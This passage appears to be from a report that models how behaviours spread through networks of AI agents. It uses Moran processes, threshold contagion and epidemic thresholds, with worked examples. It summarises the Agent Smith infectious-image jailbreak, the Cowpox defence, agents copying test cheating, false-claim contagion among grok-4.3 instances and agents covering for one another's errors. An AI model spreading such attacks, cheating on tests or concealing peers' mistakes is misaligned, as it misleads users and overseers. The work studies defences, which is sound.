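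Most real systems probably mix Birth-death and death-Birth updating. Brewster and colleagues analysed a process in which each step uses Birth-death updating with probability λ and death-Birth updating otherwise. Under their formula for graphs with only two different degrees, a neutral mutant that starts at the orchestrator of the ten-agent star has a 0.024 chance of taking over at λ = 0.9 and a 0.336 chance at λ = 0.1. At λ = 1/2, a neutral mutant's chance is exactly 1/N from any node of any undirected graph. An advantageous mutant's chance is at least 1/N from every node, so an even mixture removes the protection that the centre of a star has under pure Birth-death updating.

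Mixing the two rules can also give a mutant a probability of taking over that lies outside the range between the pure rules. In a five-node example from the same paper, a neutral mutant at one of the nodes takes over with probability 0.194 under Birth-death updating, 0.167 under death-Birth updating and 0.200 under an even mixture. Testing a team under each rule separately would therefore not be enough to bound its behaviour under a mixture.

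### Most small graphs change sides

Death-Birth updating changes the ten-node star from an amplifier into a suppressor. Under this rule, the exact formulas in *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* give a chance of takeover at r = 1.1 of 0.108 on the star, compared with 0.142 on the complete graph, and at r = 0.9 of 0.092 on the star, compared with 0.063 on the complete graph.

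Under death-Birth updating, fitness matters only when several neighbours could fill an empty node. A worker's only neighbour is the orchestrator, which it copies regardless of fitness. Only the orchestrator can choose between types, and it updates in just one step out of ten. In a large star the chance of takeover is close to r/N, so the fitness advantage hardly helps. With a hundred agents and r = 1.1, the chance is 0.011 on the star and 0.090 on the complete graph.

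Hindersin and Traulsen (2015), in *Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics*, found that the star is typical in this respect. They generated random graphs of up to 14 nodes, linking each pair of nodes with a fixed probability. For each connected graph, they solved the equations at five values of r between 0.75 and 1.75 and compared the result with the complete graph under the same updating rule. Almost all the irregular graphs were amplifiers under Birth-death updating, but under death-Birth updating almost all were suppressors and none of those tested was an amplifier. Random directed graphs were also almost all suppressors under death-Birth updating, but a mixture under Birth-death updating.

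A later survey, *Evolutionary regime transitions in structured populations*, confirmed the Birth-death half of the result for undirected graphs of up to ten nodes. Dew and Overton (2025), in *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory*, report that the survey classed 10,544 of the 11,117 connected eight-node graphs (95%) as amplifiers. Most of these effects are slight. Dew and Overton also cite work showing that large random graphs approach the complete graph's chance of takeover under Birth-death updating, though the difference between the two rules persists on large stars. *Motion, fixation probability and the choice of an evolutionary process* notes that Hindersin and Traulsen covered only fairly small networks, and only processes in which fitness affects reproduction and not survival. Current agent teams are often small enough that the first limitation doesn't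 matter, but the second could matter if agents differ in how firmly they keep a behaviour as well as in how readily others copy it.

The isothermal theorem also fails under death-Birth updating. Hindersin and Traulsen proved that a ring then has a lower chance of takeover than the complete graph for every r other than 1. For ten agents, the difference is less than 0.001 at r = 1.1, but at r = 2 the chance is 0.400 on the ring and 0.451 on the complete graph. Since the two graphs have equal chances under Birth-death updating, the ring never has a higher chance of takeover under either pure rule.

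### Limits on amplification when receivers copy

The strong amplifiers of the previous section, on which takeover becomes almost certain, cannot exist under death-Birth updating. In *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating*, Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2020) proved that the chance of takeover on any graph is at most 1 − 1/(r + 1), even if the links have directions and weights. The chance is limited because the first mutant may die before it can spread. If every node has d neighbours, the mutant's node empties before any neighbouring node does with probability 1/(d + 1), however large the mutant's advantage is.

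This limit is loose when the advantage is slight. At r = 1.1 it allows a chance of 0.524, almost six times the complete graph's 0.091 in a large population. At r = 10 it allows 0.909, compared with 0.9 on the complete graph. Tkadlec and colleagues also proved that every graph with a missing link stops amplifying once r passes a threshold of at most 2N².

Some amplifiers exist within these limits. A fan graph is a star whose outer nodes are paired, with the members of each pair mostly copying each other and seldom the centre. Svoboda and colleagues report that large fans amplify for r up to about 1.618 and raise a nearly neutral mutant's chance of taking over by up to half. The smallest known unweighted amplifier has 11 nodes. It works only for r below about 1.00075 and raises the chance by less than one part in ten million. Hindersin and Traulsen could not have found it with the values of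 r they used, so their search shows that noticeable amplifiers are rare among small unweighted graphs, but not that none exist.

Some networks amplify under both rules. Svoboda and colleagues built one by joining a fan to a Birth-death amplifier with one weak link. With 1,001 nodes and r = 1.05, this raised the chance of takeover by more than 44% under Birth-death updating and more than 14% under death-Birth updating. They proved that such networks exist for every large enough population and amplify for all r between 1 and 1.2. A large system of loosely connected teams could therefore favour a slightly more attractive behaviour under either rule. Reliable protection under both rules is harder to find, except on a graph with a single root.

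### Restarts and mixtures of the two rules

A small share of receiver-driven copying may be enough to undo the star's amplification. Tkadlec and colleagues calculated that a ten-node star at r = 2 was still slightly ahead of the complete graph when 20% of steps followed death-Birth updating (0.494 against 0.491), but far behind when half of them did (less than 0.37 against more than 0.47). Large bipartite graphs, which resemble teams with several interchangeable orchestrators, kept amplifying until almost half the steps were death-Birth, if r was close to 1.

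If a share δ of the steps follows death-Birth updating, the chance of takeover on any graph is at most r/(r + δ). For any fixed δ above 0, the chance therefore cannot approach 1 as the population grows. But when δ is small, the limit still allows a chance close to 1, such as up to 0.991 at r = 1.1 and δ = 0.01.

Dew and Overton attribute the switch to the natural death rate. In their model, an offspring can displace a node's occupant or fill a node left empty by a natural death. With no natural deaths, the model reproduces Birth-death updating, and as the natural death rate rises, it approaches death-Birth updating. For an advantageous mutant on a large star of N nodes, they estimate that the star changes from amplifier to suppressor before the natural death rate reaches 1/√N, given a resident birth rate of 1. That is 0.1 for 100 nodes and 0.01 for 10,000. They derived this estimate for very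 large populations, but their calculations and simulations for stars of 4 to 50 nodes at r = 3 agree with it.

For agents, the closest thing to a natural death is a restart with an empty context, after which the agent picks up its habits from what its neighbours have written. Frequent restarts of this kind would make a large star-shaped team a suppressor. If an agent instead restarts from a fixed and trusted prompt, it returns to its usual behaviour without copying anyone. This would remove mutants directly on any graph, but the model does not include it.

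### How the new behaviour arises

These comparisons assume uniform initialisation, meaning that the new behaviour is equally likely to start at any node. This assumption suits causes that affect agents independently, such as a malicious web page that any of them might open. A new behaviour can also arise from faulty copying, as when an agent misreads a message. Under Birth-death updating, it then appears most often at the nodes that receive the most copies. Adlam, Chatterjee and Nowak studied this case, called temperature initialisation, in *Amplifiers of selection* (2015). The chance that the new behaviour starts at a node is then proportional to the node's temperature.

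In the ten-agent star, the orchestrator has temperature 9 out of a total of 10, so 90% of new behaviours start there. At r = 1.1, the average chance of takeover is 0.9 × 0.024 + 0.1 × 0.199 = 0.041, less than a third of the complete graph's 0.148. The star loses its amplifying effect because copying errors seldom put a new behaviour in a worker, where it is less likely to be replaced. As the star grows, its chance of takeover under temperature initialisation tends to 0, according to *Construction of arbitrarily strong amplifiers of natural selection using evolutionary graph theory*.

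The same change affects other graphs. *Fixation probability and fixation time in structured populations* repeated its calculation for all connected eight-node graphs with temperature initialisation at r = 1.1. None was an amplifier, and takeover was both most likely and fastest on the complete graph, so the trade-off between chance and time disappeared. Weighted links can restore amplification. In one design from the same paper, the outer nodes of a bipartite graph mostly overwrite themselves and seldom send a copy elsewhere. For large populations, this restores the star's takeover chance of 1 − 1/r² even when new behaviours arise from copying errors. Workers that mostly reread their own notes would approximate this design.

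Under death-Birth updating, copying errors appear evenly across the nodes, because every node is equally likely to empty and receive a copy. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* adds the case in which the individual that reproduced keeps the altered copy and the faithful copy moves. This could describe an orchestrator that changes its own approach while passing the old one to a worker. New behaviours then start mostly at the hub, where they are most likely to take over under death-Birth updating. The table gives the chance of takeover for ten agents in all four cases.

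| Graph and copying rule | Where the behaviour starts | r = 0.9 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, Birth-death | any node equally | 0.041 | 0.182 |
| Star, Birth-death | in proportion to temperature | 0.009 | 0.041 |
| Star, death-Birth | any node equally | 0.092 | 0.108 |
| Star, death-Birth | in proportion to temperature | 0.436 | 0.473 |
| Complete graph, Birth-death | any node | 0.059 | 0.148 |
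| Complete graph, death-Birth | any node | 0.063 | 0.142 |

At r = 1.1, the chance of takeover in the same ten-agent star ranges from 4% to 47%, depending on the copying rule and the starting point. A diagram of the links alone therefore cannot show whether a star is safe.

A team can spend much of its time in a new behaviour that is unlikely to take over, because the old behaviour may be just as unlikely to return. Suppose that errors occasionally turn either of two behaviours into the other, and that agents copy the second 10% more readily. On the star with Birth-death updating and temperature initialisation, the second behaviour spreads from a single agent to the whole team with probability 0.041, and the first does so with probability 0.010. In the long run, the team spends about 81% of its time in the second behaviour, compared with 70% on the complete graph. On the star with death-Birth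 updating, the share is only 52% to 54%, because switches in the two directions are almost equally likely.

### Copying that targets the other type

In the standard process, many copies land on nodes that already have the sender's type, so they change nothing. Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*, introduced replacers, which always overwrite a neighbour of the other type when they reproduce, if they have one. One of their examples is people who try to spread an opinion by concentrating on contacts who disagree. Agents can do the same, including those that try to "cure" others of a new behaviour.

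Pecho, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Replacers and their evolutionary stability in the Moran process on graphs*, studied what happens when residents and invader both target the other type. On the complete graph with i mutants, the number of mutants rises whenever a mutant reproduces and falls whenever a resident does. The chance of a fall divided by the chance of a rise is therefore

(N − i)/(ir)

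With one mutant among ten agents and r = 1.1, all nine residents target the same mutant, so the odds that the first change removes it rather than adding a second are 9 to 1.1. The first change therefore removes the mutant 89% of the time, compared with 48% in the standard process.

To get the chance of takeover, multiply these ratios together for i = 1 up to k, add up the products for every k from 0 to N − 1, and take the inverse of the sum. Each product equals the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1, divided by r^k. By the binomial theorem the sum is (1 + 1/r)^(N−1), and so

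**chance of takeover = (1 + 1/r)^−(N−1)**

For ten agents, this probability is 0.003 at r = 1.1, compared with 0.148 in the standard process, and 0.026 at r = 2, compared with 0.5.

This protection weakens quickly when several agents start the new behaviour at once, because targeting favours whichever type is in the majority. At r = 1.1, two starters take over with probability 0.027, five with probability 0.558, and six with probability 0.791, which is higher than the 0.709 of the standard process. This could be a problem if copies of one model tend to start the same new behaviour together.

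The number of links now matters even on regular graphs. If every node has at least D neighbours, the chance of takeover is at most (1 + 1/r)^−D. On a ring, only two residents can attack the first mutant, and the chance of takeover for ten agents at r = 1.1 is 0.083, about 28 times that on the complete graph. Pecho and colleagues also solved the equations for all 853 connected graphs with seven nodes. At every value of r they tried, from 0 to 5, takeover was least likely on the complete graph and most likely on the path, where the nodes form a line. If the first mutant is at the end of a path, the mutants never face more than one resident at a time. Their number is then always r times as likely to rise as to fall, so the chance of takeover is the same as in the standard process.

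The ranking of all graphs between these extremes was computed for seven nodes, not proved for every size. Pecho and colleagues proved that, for graphs with more than two nodes, mutual targeting keeps the average chance of takeover below the standard process's value on the complete graph when r is close to 1 or at least 2. Their calculations suggest that the same holds for values of r in between.

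Graphs with the same number of links per node can differ greatly in how well they resist a mutant. In simulations of 100 nodes with four links each, a mutant with r = 1.5 took over in fewer than 0.2% of runs on a square grid, but in more than 7% on a chain of small, tightly linked clusters. Once mutants fill a cluster in the chain, only a few links expose them to the rest of the graph. Expanders, graphs in which every group of nodes has many links to the rest, gave the best protection. For at least half of all large random graphs with four links per node, the chance of takeover is exponentially small in the number of nodes for r up to 1.9. Dividing agents into small compartments to contain a new behaviour could therefore help it become established, if the agents would otherwise have corrected one another.

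The outcome is very different when only the invader targets the other type. The 2025 paper shows that targeting does nothing for a lone mutant on the complete graph, because all its neighbours are residents. It helps more as mutants become common, when more of their copies would replace other mutants under the standard process. For large N, targeting raises a neutral invader's chance of takeover from 1/N to about √(2/(πN)). For an advantageous invader in a large population, the chance stays close to 1 − 1/r, because most failures happen at the start. In a team of ten, the benefit comes early enough to matter, as the table shows for r = 1.1.

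| Who targets the other type | Complete graph | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (standard process) | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| Only the residents | 0.0004 | 0.003 |
| Residents and invader | 0.003 | 0.083 |
| Only the invader | 0.268 | 0.375 |

In all three cases with targeting, takeover is more likely on the ring than on the complete graph. The ring was a safe choice only when agents copied without regard to type.

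Targeting also makes a takeover hard to undo. Once a neutral targeting behaviour has spread to nine of ten agents on the complete graph, the last ordinary agent's behaviour has about a 1 in 4,800 chance of spreading back to the whole team, compared with 1 in 10 without targeting. Pecho and colleagues calculated that in large, well-mixed populations with rare mutations, replacers are more common in the long run even if they reproduce at only 1/e, or 37%, of the ordinary rate. A behaviour that makes agents seek out and convert those without it could therefore persist even if each agent passes it on much less often than normal work.

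## Models of social support and of infection

In the Moran process, a behaviour has the same relative fitness wherever it appears and spreads only by replacing a neighbour's behaviour. In models of social support, whether an agent adopts a behaviour depends on what its neighbours already do. In models of infection, one contact can be enough for an agent to adopt a behaviour, and the agent loses it through correction rather than by copying another agent.

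### Cooperation and the number of neighbours

Suppose agents can review one another's code. Writing a review uses time and tokens worth c to the reviewer, and the review is worth b to the agent that receives it. If every agent is equally likely to interact with every other, agents that skip reviews always do better than those that write them, and reviewing dies out.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, asked when links between individuals can change that outcome. In their model, a cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours, each of whom gains b, while a defector pays nothing. Under death-Birth updating on a regular graph, they found that selection favours cooperation if

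**b/c > k**

Here, "favours" means that a single cooperator takes over with probability above 1/N. The derivation assumes that the population is much larger than k and that the game affects fitness only slightly.

The rule follows from how vacant nodes are filled. When a node becomes vacant, a cooperator and a defector next to it may compete to fill it. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and because cooperators cluster, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among them. It therefore gains an extra b but loses ck. Under Birth-death updating, the competing cooperator and defector are neighbours. The defector benefits from the cooperator beside it, which cancels the advantage the cooperator gets from clustering, so selection never favours cooperation. If agents can also keep their own strategy when they compare it with their neighbours', b/c must exceed k + 2 for selection to favour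 cooperation.

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, extended the result to every graph. They traced each individual's behaviour back through the neighbours it came from, which amounts to a random walk on the graph. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average times until two such walks meet, if they start one, two or three random steps apart. The ratio of benefit to cost then has to exceed

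**t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)**

The distances reflect competition for vacant nodes. A cooperator's rivals for a vacant node are two steps from the cooperator, and the neighbours who help those rivals are three steps away.

On a ring of ten agents the three times are 9, 8 and 12, so reviews must be worth 8/3, or about 2.67, times their cost. For any regular graph the formula becomes (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). In a team of ten, the critical ratio is 6 with three links per agent and 16 with four, and with five or more links no benefit is large enough. In a small team, the required benefit therefore rises much faster with the number of links than the rule b/c > k suggests.

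A star network never favours cooperation, but Allen and colleagues found that two large stars joined at their hubs favour it once the ratio of benefit to cost (b/c) exceeds 5/2. A company could make this change by splitting one orchestrator's workers between two orchestrators that exchange messages. Strong ties between pairs help most. If every agent deals mainly with one partner, the critical b/c ratio approaches 1, at which point any favour whose benefit exceeds its cost can spread. Of 1.3 million random graphs with 100 to 150 nodes, 71% allowed cooperation at some ratio.

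Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) later showed, in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, that an isothermal graph affects games through a single number, its effective degree. Isothermal graphs all give a mutant of constant fitness the same chance of taking over the population. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* reports that on large irregular graphs the critical ratio is close to the average degree when all nodes update equally often, and lower when well-connected nodes update less often. An orchestrator that keeps its context while its workers restart would be a well-connected node that updates less often.

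These results have ambiguous implications for safety. The theory concerns benefits to other agents, not to users, so links that help agents check one another's work would also help them cover up one another's mistakes. The results also hold only if agents copy whichever neighbour does better, which a developer would have to check first.

### Conventions that need a share of the neighbours

Some behaviours, such as using a particular file format or marking a passed test in an agreed way, are worth adopting only if others have adopted them. *Contagion* (Morris, 2000) studies agents that switch to a new convention when at least a given share of their neighbours use it. The contagion threshold of an infinite network is the largest required share at which some finite group of initial adopters can still convert the whole population.

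On a line, where everyone has two neighbours, the threshold is 1/2. Two adjacent starters convert the agents on either side of them, who convert the next two, and so on. Morris proved that no network has a higher threshold. The threshold is 1/4 on a square grid and 1/(m + 1) in a hierarchy where everyone has one superior and m subordinates. In a large delegation tree with nine subordinates per agent, a convention can therefore spread downwards only if agents adopt it once a tenth of their neighbours have. The exception is agents at the bottom of a finite tree, who follow their superior whatever share they require, because it is their only neighbour.

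Cohesive groups, whose members have most of their links to one another, keep new conventions out. One of Morris's examples is a row of fully linked teams in which each agent also has one contact in each adjacent team. With nine agents per team, each agent has ten neighbours, eight of them teammates. A convention that fills one team spreads to the next only if the required share of adopting neighbours is at most 0.1. If the required share is between 0.1 and 0.8, the convention stays in that team indefinitely, because the scarcity of links between teams also prevents the agents outside, who behave normally, from displacing it.

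Local links also speed up some changes. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) compares populations in which players meet at random with populations in which they meet only a few neighbours. Players usually choose the best reply to what others do, but sometimes experiment. Over time this favours the risk-dominant convention, which is the better choice for a player who expects half of the others to use it. In a large population with random meetings, the convention players use depends largely on history, because a change would take too long. With small neighbourhoods, the risk-dominant convention can take over within a reasonable time.

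Suppose that each agent in a team of ten adopts a convention when at least 40% of its neighbours use it, and tries it by mistake in 1% of rounds. On a ring, the convention spreads to the whole team if two adjacent agents make the mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 1,000 rounds. The other eight then follow within four rounds. On the complete graph, four agents have to make the mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 500,000 rounds. Ellison et al. (2016) note that the expected wait grows exponentially with population size if everyone responds to everyone and the error rate is constant.

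*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) cites Ellison's result as a foundation for its work on language models. It found that some models gave more antisocial answers to questionnaires after playing social dilemma games. Each game had three players who all interacted with one another, so the experiments did not test whether local links speed up this change.

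### Behaviours that need more than one confirmation

In a simple contagion, each contact with an adopter has its own chance of passing the behaviour on, as with a disease. In a complex contagion, people or agents usually need to hear from several adopters before they adopt the behaviour themselves. The difference matters most in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of one another. Clustering slows a simple contagion because many contacts reach agents who already have the behaviour. It can help a complex contagion because an agent is more likely to hear from several adopters.

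A ring of ten agents, each linked to the two nearest agents on each side, is a clustered network. Suppose an agent adopts a behaviour once two of its neighbours have it, and agents 1 and 2 have it at the start.

1. Agents 3 and 10 are each linked to both starters, so they adopt in the first round.
2. Agent 4 now has adopters 2 and 3 as neighbours, and agent 9 has adopters 10 and 1, so both adopt in the second round.
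3. Agents 5 and 8 adopt in the third round, and agents 6 and 7 in the fourth.

If four of the 20 links (2–3, 6–7, 1–10 and 5–6) are replaced with 2–7, 3–6, 1–6 and 5–10, every agent still has four links, but no agent is linked to both starters. As a result, none ever sees two adopters, and the behaviour stays with agents 1 and 2.

In larger networks, random links are enough to have this effect. With 100 agents, the behaviour would spread to the whole clustered ring in 49 rounds. If each agent had the same number of links, but to random agents, two linked starters would share no neighbour about 91% of the time, and in those cases the behaviour would stop at once.

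Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, compared how a behaviour spread through clustered and random networks in six trials with 1,528 people. Each participant had six or eight anonymous "health buddies" and received a message whenever one of them joined a health forum. The number of buddies was the same in both kinds of network. On average, 53.77% of people in the clustered networks joined, compared with 38.26% in the random ones, and the behaviour spread more than four times as fast. People were significantly more likely to join after two messages than after one, and a third message had a smaller effect.

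The advantage of clustering depends on how rarely people adopt after a single contact. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) gave agents a small chance of adopting when only one neighbour had done so. In their simulations of 1,000 agents, the behaviour spread faster on a network with random long links than on the clustered ring when this chance exceeded 0.0074. They proved that the required chance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the number of agents, N, grows. They also state that, without such early adoption, rewiring a single link stops the spread on the small ring. This is mistaken, because the behaviour can still travel round the other side.

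A developer who wants to know whether clustering is dangerous could measure how often an agent adopts a behaviour after seeing it once and after seeing it twice. In Vaid's experiment, nearly all agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, which suggests that cheating on tests spreads as a simple contagion. Conventions may spread differently. The section on large simulations covers the critical mass needed to overturn a convention among language models.

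### The invasion factor

Infection models start with a few adopters in a population that otherwise behaves normally. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) uses one to follow a false claim as it spreads between agents. An agent may not have seen the claim, may have received it without repeating it, may be repeating it as true, or may have rejected it and kept the correction. The correction can fade, leaving the agent susceptible to the claim again.

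Two quantities describe how the claim passes along a link. The susceptibility q is the chance that an exposure leads the receiving agent to adopt the claim. It falls if agents already hold a correction or check claims before repeating them. The exposure τ is the average number of times an adopter exposes each neighbour to the claim before being corrected.

Write A for the link matrix, in which the entry for a pair of agents is 1 if they are linked and 0 if they are not. If xⱼ is the expected number of adoptions by agent j in one generation of the spread, then agent i is expected to adopt

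qτ × (the sum of xⱼ over all neighbours j of i)

times in the next. Each generation therefore multiplies the whole list of numbers by the matrix qτA. After many generations, the average growth per generation depends only on the largest eigenvalue of A, written λ, which is the largest factor by which A can stretch a list of numbers without changing their proportions. The result is

**invasion factor = qτλ**

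The claim tends to die out if the factor is below 1 and to grow if it is above 1. This is the classical epidemic threshold. In *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026), an infection persists when its transmission rate divided by its recovery rate exceeds 1/λ.

On a regular graph, λ is the number of links per agent. A hub raises λ well above the average number of links per agent. In the ten-agent star, an adopting worker converts the orchestrator qτ times on average, and an adopting orchestrator converts 9qτ workers. Two generations therefore multiply the number of adopters by 9(qτ)², or 3qτ per generation. This makes λ 3, although the average agent has 1.8 links. With 100 workers, λ would be 10, while the average would stay below 2.

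The table gives the invasion factor when an adopter converts each neighbour 0.25 times on average. The third row assumes that a claim spreads from the shared file as readily as from an agent.

| Links in the ten-agent system | Largest eigenvalue λ | Invasion factor at qτ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.50 |
| Star | 3 | 0.75 |
| Star with the shared file as a node | 4.77 | 1.19 |
| Complete graph | 9 | 2.25 |

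The shared file is enough on its own to move the star across the threshold. *Local Reproduction Numbers for Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Epidemic Processes* (2026) also treats infrastructure as nodes that can transmit an infection, and assigns each node a reproduction number for each source that can infect it. For agents, these numbers could show whether a worker is more at risk from other agents or from the file.

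The ring and the complete graph gave the same chance of takeover in the Moran process, where extra links let the usual behaviour overwrite the new one as often as they let the new one spread. Their invasion factors differ 4.5-fold because the usual behaviour doesn't spread in an infection model, so extra links help only the new behaviour.

The factor describes the start of an outbreak in an idealised population. It includes conversions of agents who have had the behaviour before, such as the worker who passed it to the orchestrator. If corrected agents do not take up the behaviour again, the factor overstates the danger, particularly in a star network.

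Several groups applied this approach to language-model agents in 2026, but their definitions differ, so a value of 1.1 would mean very different things in their papers. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) takes each type of session in which an agent has gone "rogue" and divides the rate at which it passes that state on by the rate at which it recovers. It warns that developers must estimate the resulting threshold for each deployment and cannot read it from a benchmark of single agents. Jamshidi's *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the largest eigenvalue, which indicates whether errors grow, from the average number of new errors that one unsupported claim produces. Liu's *Contagion Networks* (2026), which tracks how preferences pass between agents, counts every agent's influence on itself as 1, so the largest eigenvalue can't fall below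 1 even when nothing spreads.

### Agent Smith

An early paper, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), applied an infection model to AI agents. It simulated up to a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images and text. The agents stored pictures in memory and showed them to one another. A manipulated picture could make an agent give harmful answers and pass the picture on. When one such picture was placed in a single agent's memory, almost all of the million agents carried it and behaved harmfully after 27 to 31 rounds of conversation.

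In each round, the simulation paired the agents at random, and one of each pair asked a question and showed a picture. A carrier that asked the question infected its partner with probability β, and every carrier recovered with probability γ. If x is the share of carriers, the change in x per round is approximately

βx(1 − x)/2 − γx

The factor 1/2 appears because an agent asks the questions only half the time. When carriers are rare, 1 − x is close to 1, so their number grows only if β/2 exceeds γ. The infection dies out if β ≤ 2γ. Otherwise, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, half the agents carry the picture in the long run. If the recovery rate γ doubles to 0.4, the infection dies out.

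The number of rounds needed to infect a given share of agents grows with the logarithm of the population. Gu and colleagues calculated that if exposure always causes infection and agents never recover, a billion agents would take only about 14 rounds more than a million. A large population therefore offers little protection once the infection is above the threshold. The size of each agent's memory matters more, because an agent recovers when newer pictures push the infectious one out, which takes longer in a larger memory.

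Gu and colleagues left open how to build a defence that meets the condition β ≤ 2γ. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed one that runs on only a few agents. When one of these agents detects a harmful picture, it produces a harmless "cure" that other agents retrieve from memory in preference to the original. The cure spreads through the same conversations as the infection. Wu and colleagues proved that the cure eliminates the infection if it converts carriers faster than the infection converts cured agents, under the simplifying assumption that agents almost never recover without the cure.

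*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026), which presents a rival defence, objects that a contagious cure makes the agents' answers more alike and suppresses the infection without restoring the agents. The cure also relies on the openness that made the attack possible, so a developer who cut links to slow an infection would also slow the cure.

### How many links accuracy needs

If the infection threshold were the only concern, the best graph would have no links, but developers link agents so that they can catch one another's errors. Niu and colleagues therefore added a minimum accuracy requirement. In their benchmark, each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its k neighbours. The answers are independent and equally likely to be correct. The minimum accuracy then determines a minimum degree, k*.

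The invasion factor sets a maximum. The largest eigenvalue of an undirected graph is never below its average degree, and the average degree is never below the minimum degree. Every graph that meets the accuracy target therefore has an invasion factor of at least qτk*. A regular graph with exactly k* links per agent reaches this lower limit, so if such a graph exists, it is the safest one that is accurate enough. On regular graphs, the usable degrees are those with

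**k* ≤ k < 1/(qτ)**

Niu and colleagues give an example with 32 agents, each correct 65% of the time, and a target accuracy of 90%. The vote needs 17 answers to reach that target, so each agent needs 16 neighbours. With an exposure of 0.12 per link, the result depends on susceptibility.

| Susceptibility q | Degree must be below | Usable degrees for 32 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 50 | 16 to 31 |
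| 1/3 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 12.5 | none |

At a susceptibility of 2/3, no arrangement of links is both accurate and below the threshold, so the developer would have to make agents more accurate, more sceptical or quicker to accept corrections. In the middle row, removing hubs helps because an irregular graph has a larger eigenvalue than a regular graph with the same minimum degree.

The threshold is less sharp in a finite team. Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 outbreaks on graphs of 32 nodes and found that some succeeded below the threshold, while most failed above it. They counted an outbreak as successful if at least seven agents repeated the false claim. At a susceptibility of 1/3, 4.6% of outbreaks succeeded with 16 links per agent (an invasion factor of 0.64) and 19.6% with 30 links (a factor of 1.20).

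The accuracy requirement is probably too optimistic for agents that run on the same model. If all the agents make the same mistake on 15% of tasks, a majority vote can be right at most 85% of the time. Adding more links would then increase contagion without raising accuracy to the target.

### When the number of links does not matter

These limits assume that each link carries the same exposure, so an agent with twice as many neighbours spreads a claim twice as widely. Niu and colleagues also considered a fixed sender budget, in which each adopter divides a total exposure of B evenly among its k neighbours, so each link carries B/k.

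In matrix terms, the entries in each sender's column now add up to B. A matrix of non-negative numbers whose columns all have the same sum has that sum as its largest eigenvalue, so

**invasion factor = qB**

for every graph in which each agent can send to at least one other. The number of links drops out, and so do the hubs: the ten-agent star and the complete graph have the same threshold. Agent Smith's random conversations are an example. A carrier shows its picture to half an agent per round, on average, for 1/γ rounds, which gives an invasion factor of β/(2γ) in a population of any size.

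The right assumption depends on the channel. An agent that writes individual messages has limited time and tokens, so more contacts mean fewer messages to each. A line in a shared file takes the same effort to write whether two agents read it or two hundred, so each extra reader adds exposure. If agents would send the same number of messages anyway, limiting the number of direct contacts may therefore change the threshold very little, while limiting who reads the file could change it a lot.

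The theorem applies to the threshold, not to the size or speed of an outbreak. In simulations that held the budget fixed and the invasion factor at 1.2, outbreaks still occurred in 15.8% to 28.2% of runs, depending on the number of links.

### The experiment with grok-4.3

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six instances of xAI's model grok-4.3, linked in a ring, in a graph with four links per agent, or in the complete graph. They used 36 fictional questions, each with two possible answers. In each run, one agent asserted the wrong answer, and its neighbours had to choose between that report and a private source that supported the right answer.

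| Links per agent | Neighbours who adopted the error at once | Share of exposed neighbours who adopted it | Share of the other agents ever in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Averaged over all 36 questions, more links exposed more neighbours to the error but did not make each neighbour more likely to believe it. Averaged over the 12 questions on which the researchers let the error run its course, it ultimately reached no more agents with five links than with four.

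These numbers follow almost entirely from the design. The prompts gave a colleague's report a reliability of 0.80 and the private sources reliabilities between 0.74 and 0.90. In all 420 decisions, the model sided with the more reliable source, or answered that it was unsure when the two were equal. Two of the six private sources were below 0.80, so a third of exposed agents adopted the error, and exposing two, four or five neighbours produced an average of 0.667, 1.333 or 1.667 new adopters. Niu and colleagues describe the experiment as a controlled test of instruction-following, not an estimate of how readily agents believe one another's false claims. Measuring that would require letting the agents judge for themselves how far to trust a colleague.

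## Bacterial experiments and models with groups at each node

In the graphs so far, each node represents one agent. A node can also represent a group, such as a team with its own memory file or many copies of an agent running from the same prompt. A new behaviour then has to spread within groups as well as between them. Biologists have studied this case with bacteria, where each node is a culture of up to billions of cells.

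### A resistant mutant in four cultures

In *Experimental evidence that network topology can accelerate the spread of beneficial mutations*, Chakraborty, Nemzer and Kassen (2023) grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in networks of four cultures. Every culture contained a low dose of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which gave a resistant mutant a fitness advantage of about 20%. One culture started with one mutant per thousand ordinary cells, and the other three had none. Each day the researchers exchanged some cells between cultures and moved a sample of each culture to fresh medium. In the star network, three outer cultures exchanged cells only with a central one, and the mutant started in an outer culture. In the comparison network, all four cultures exchanged cells equally with one another, as on the complete graph.

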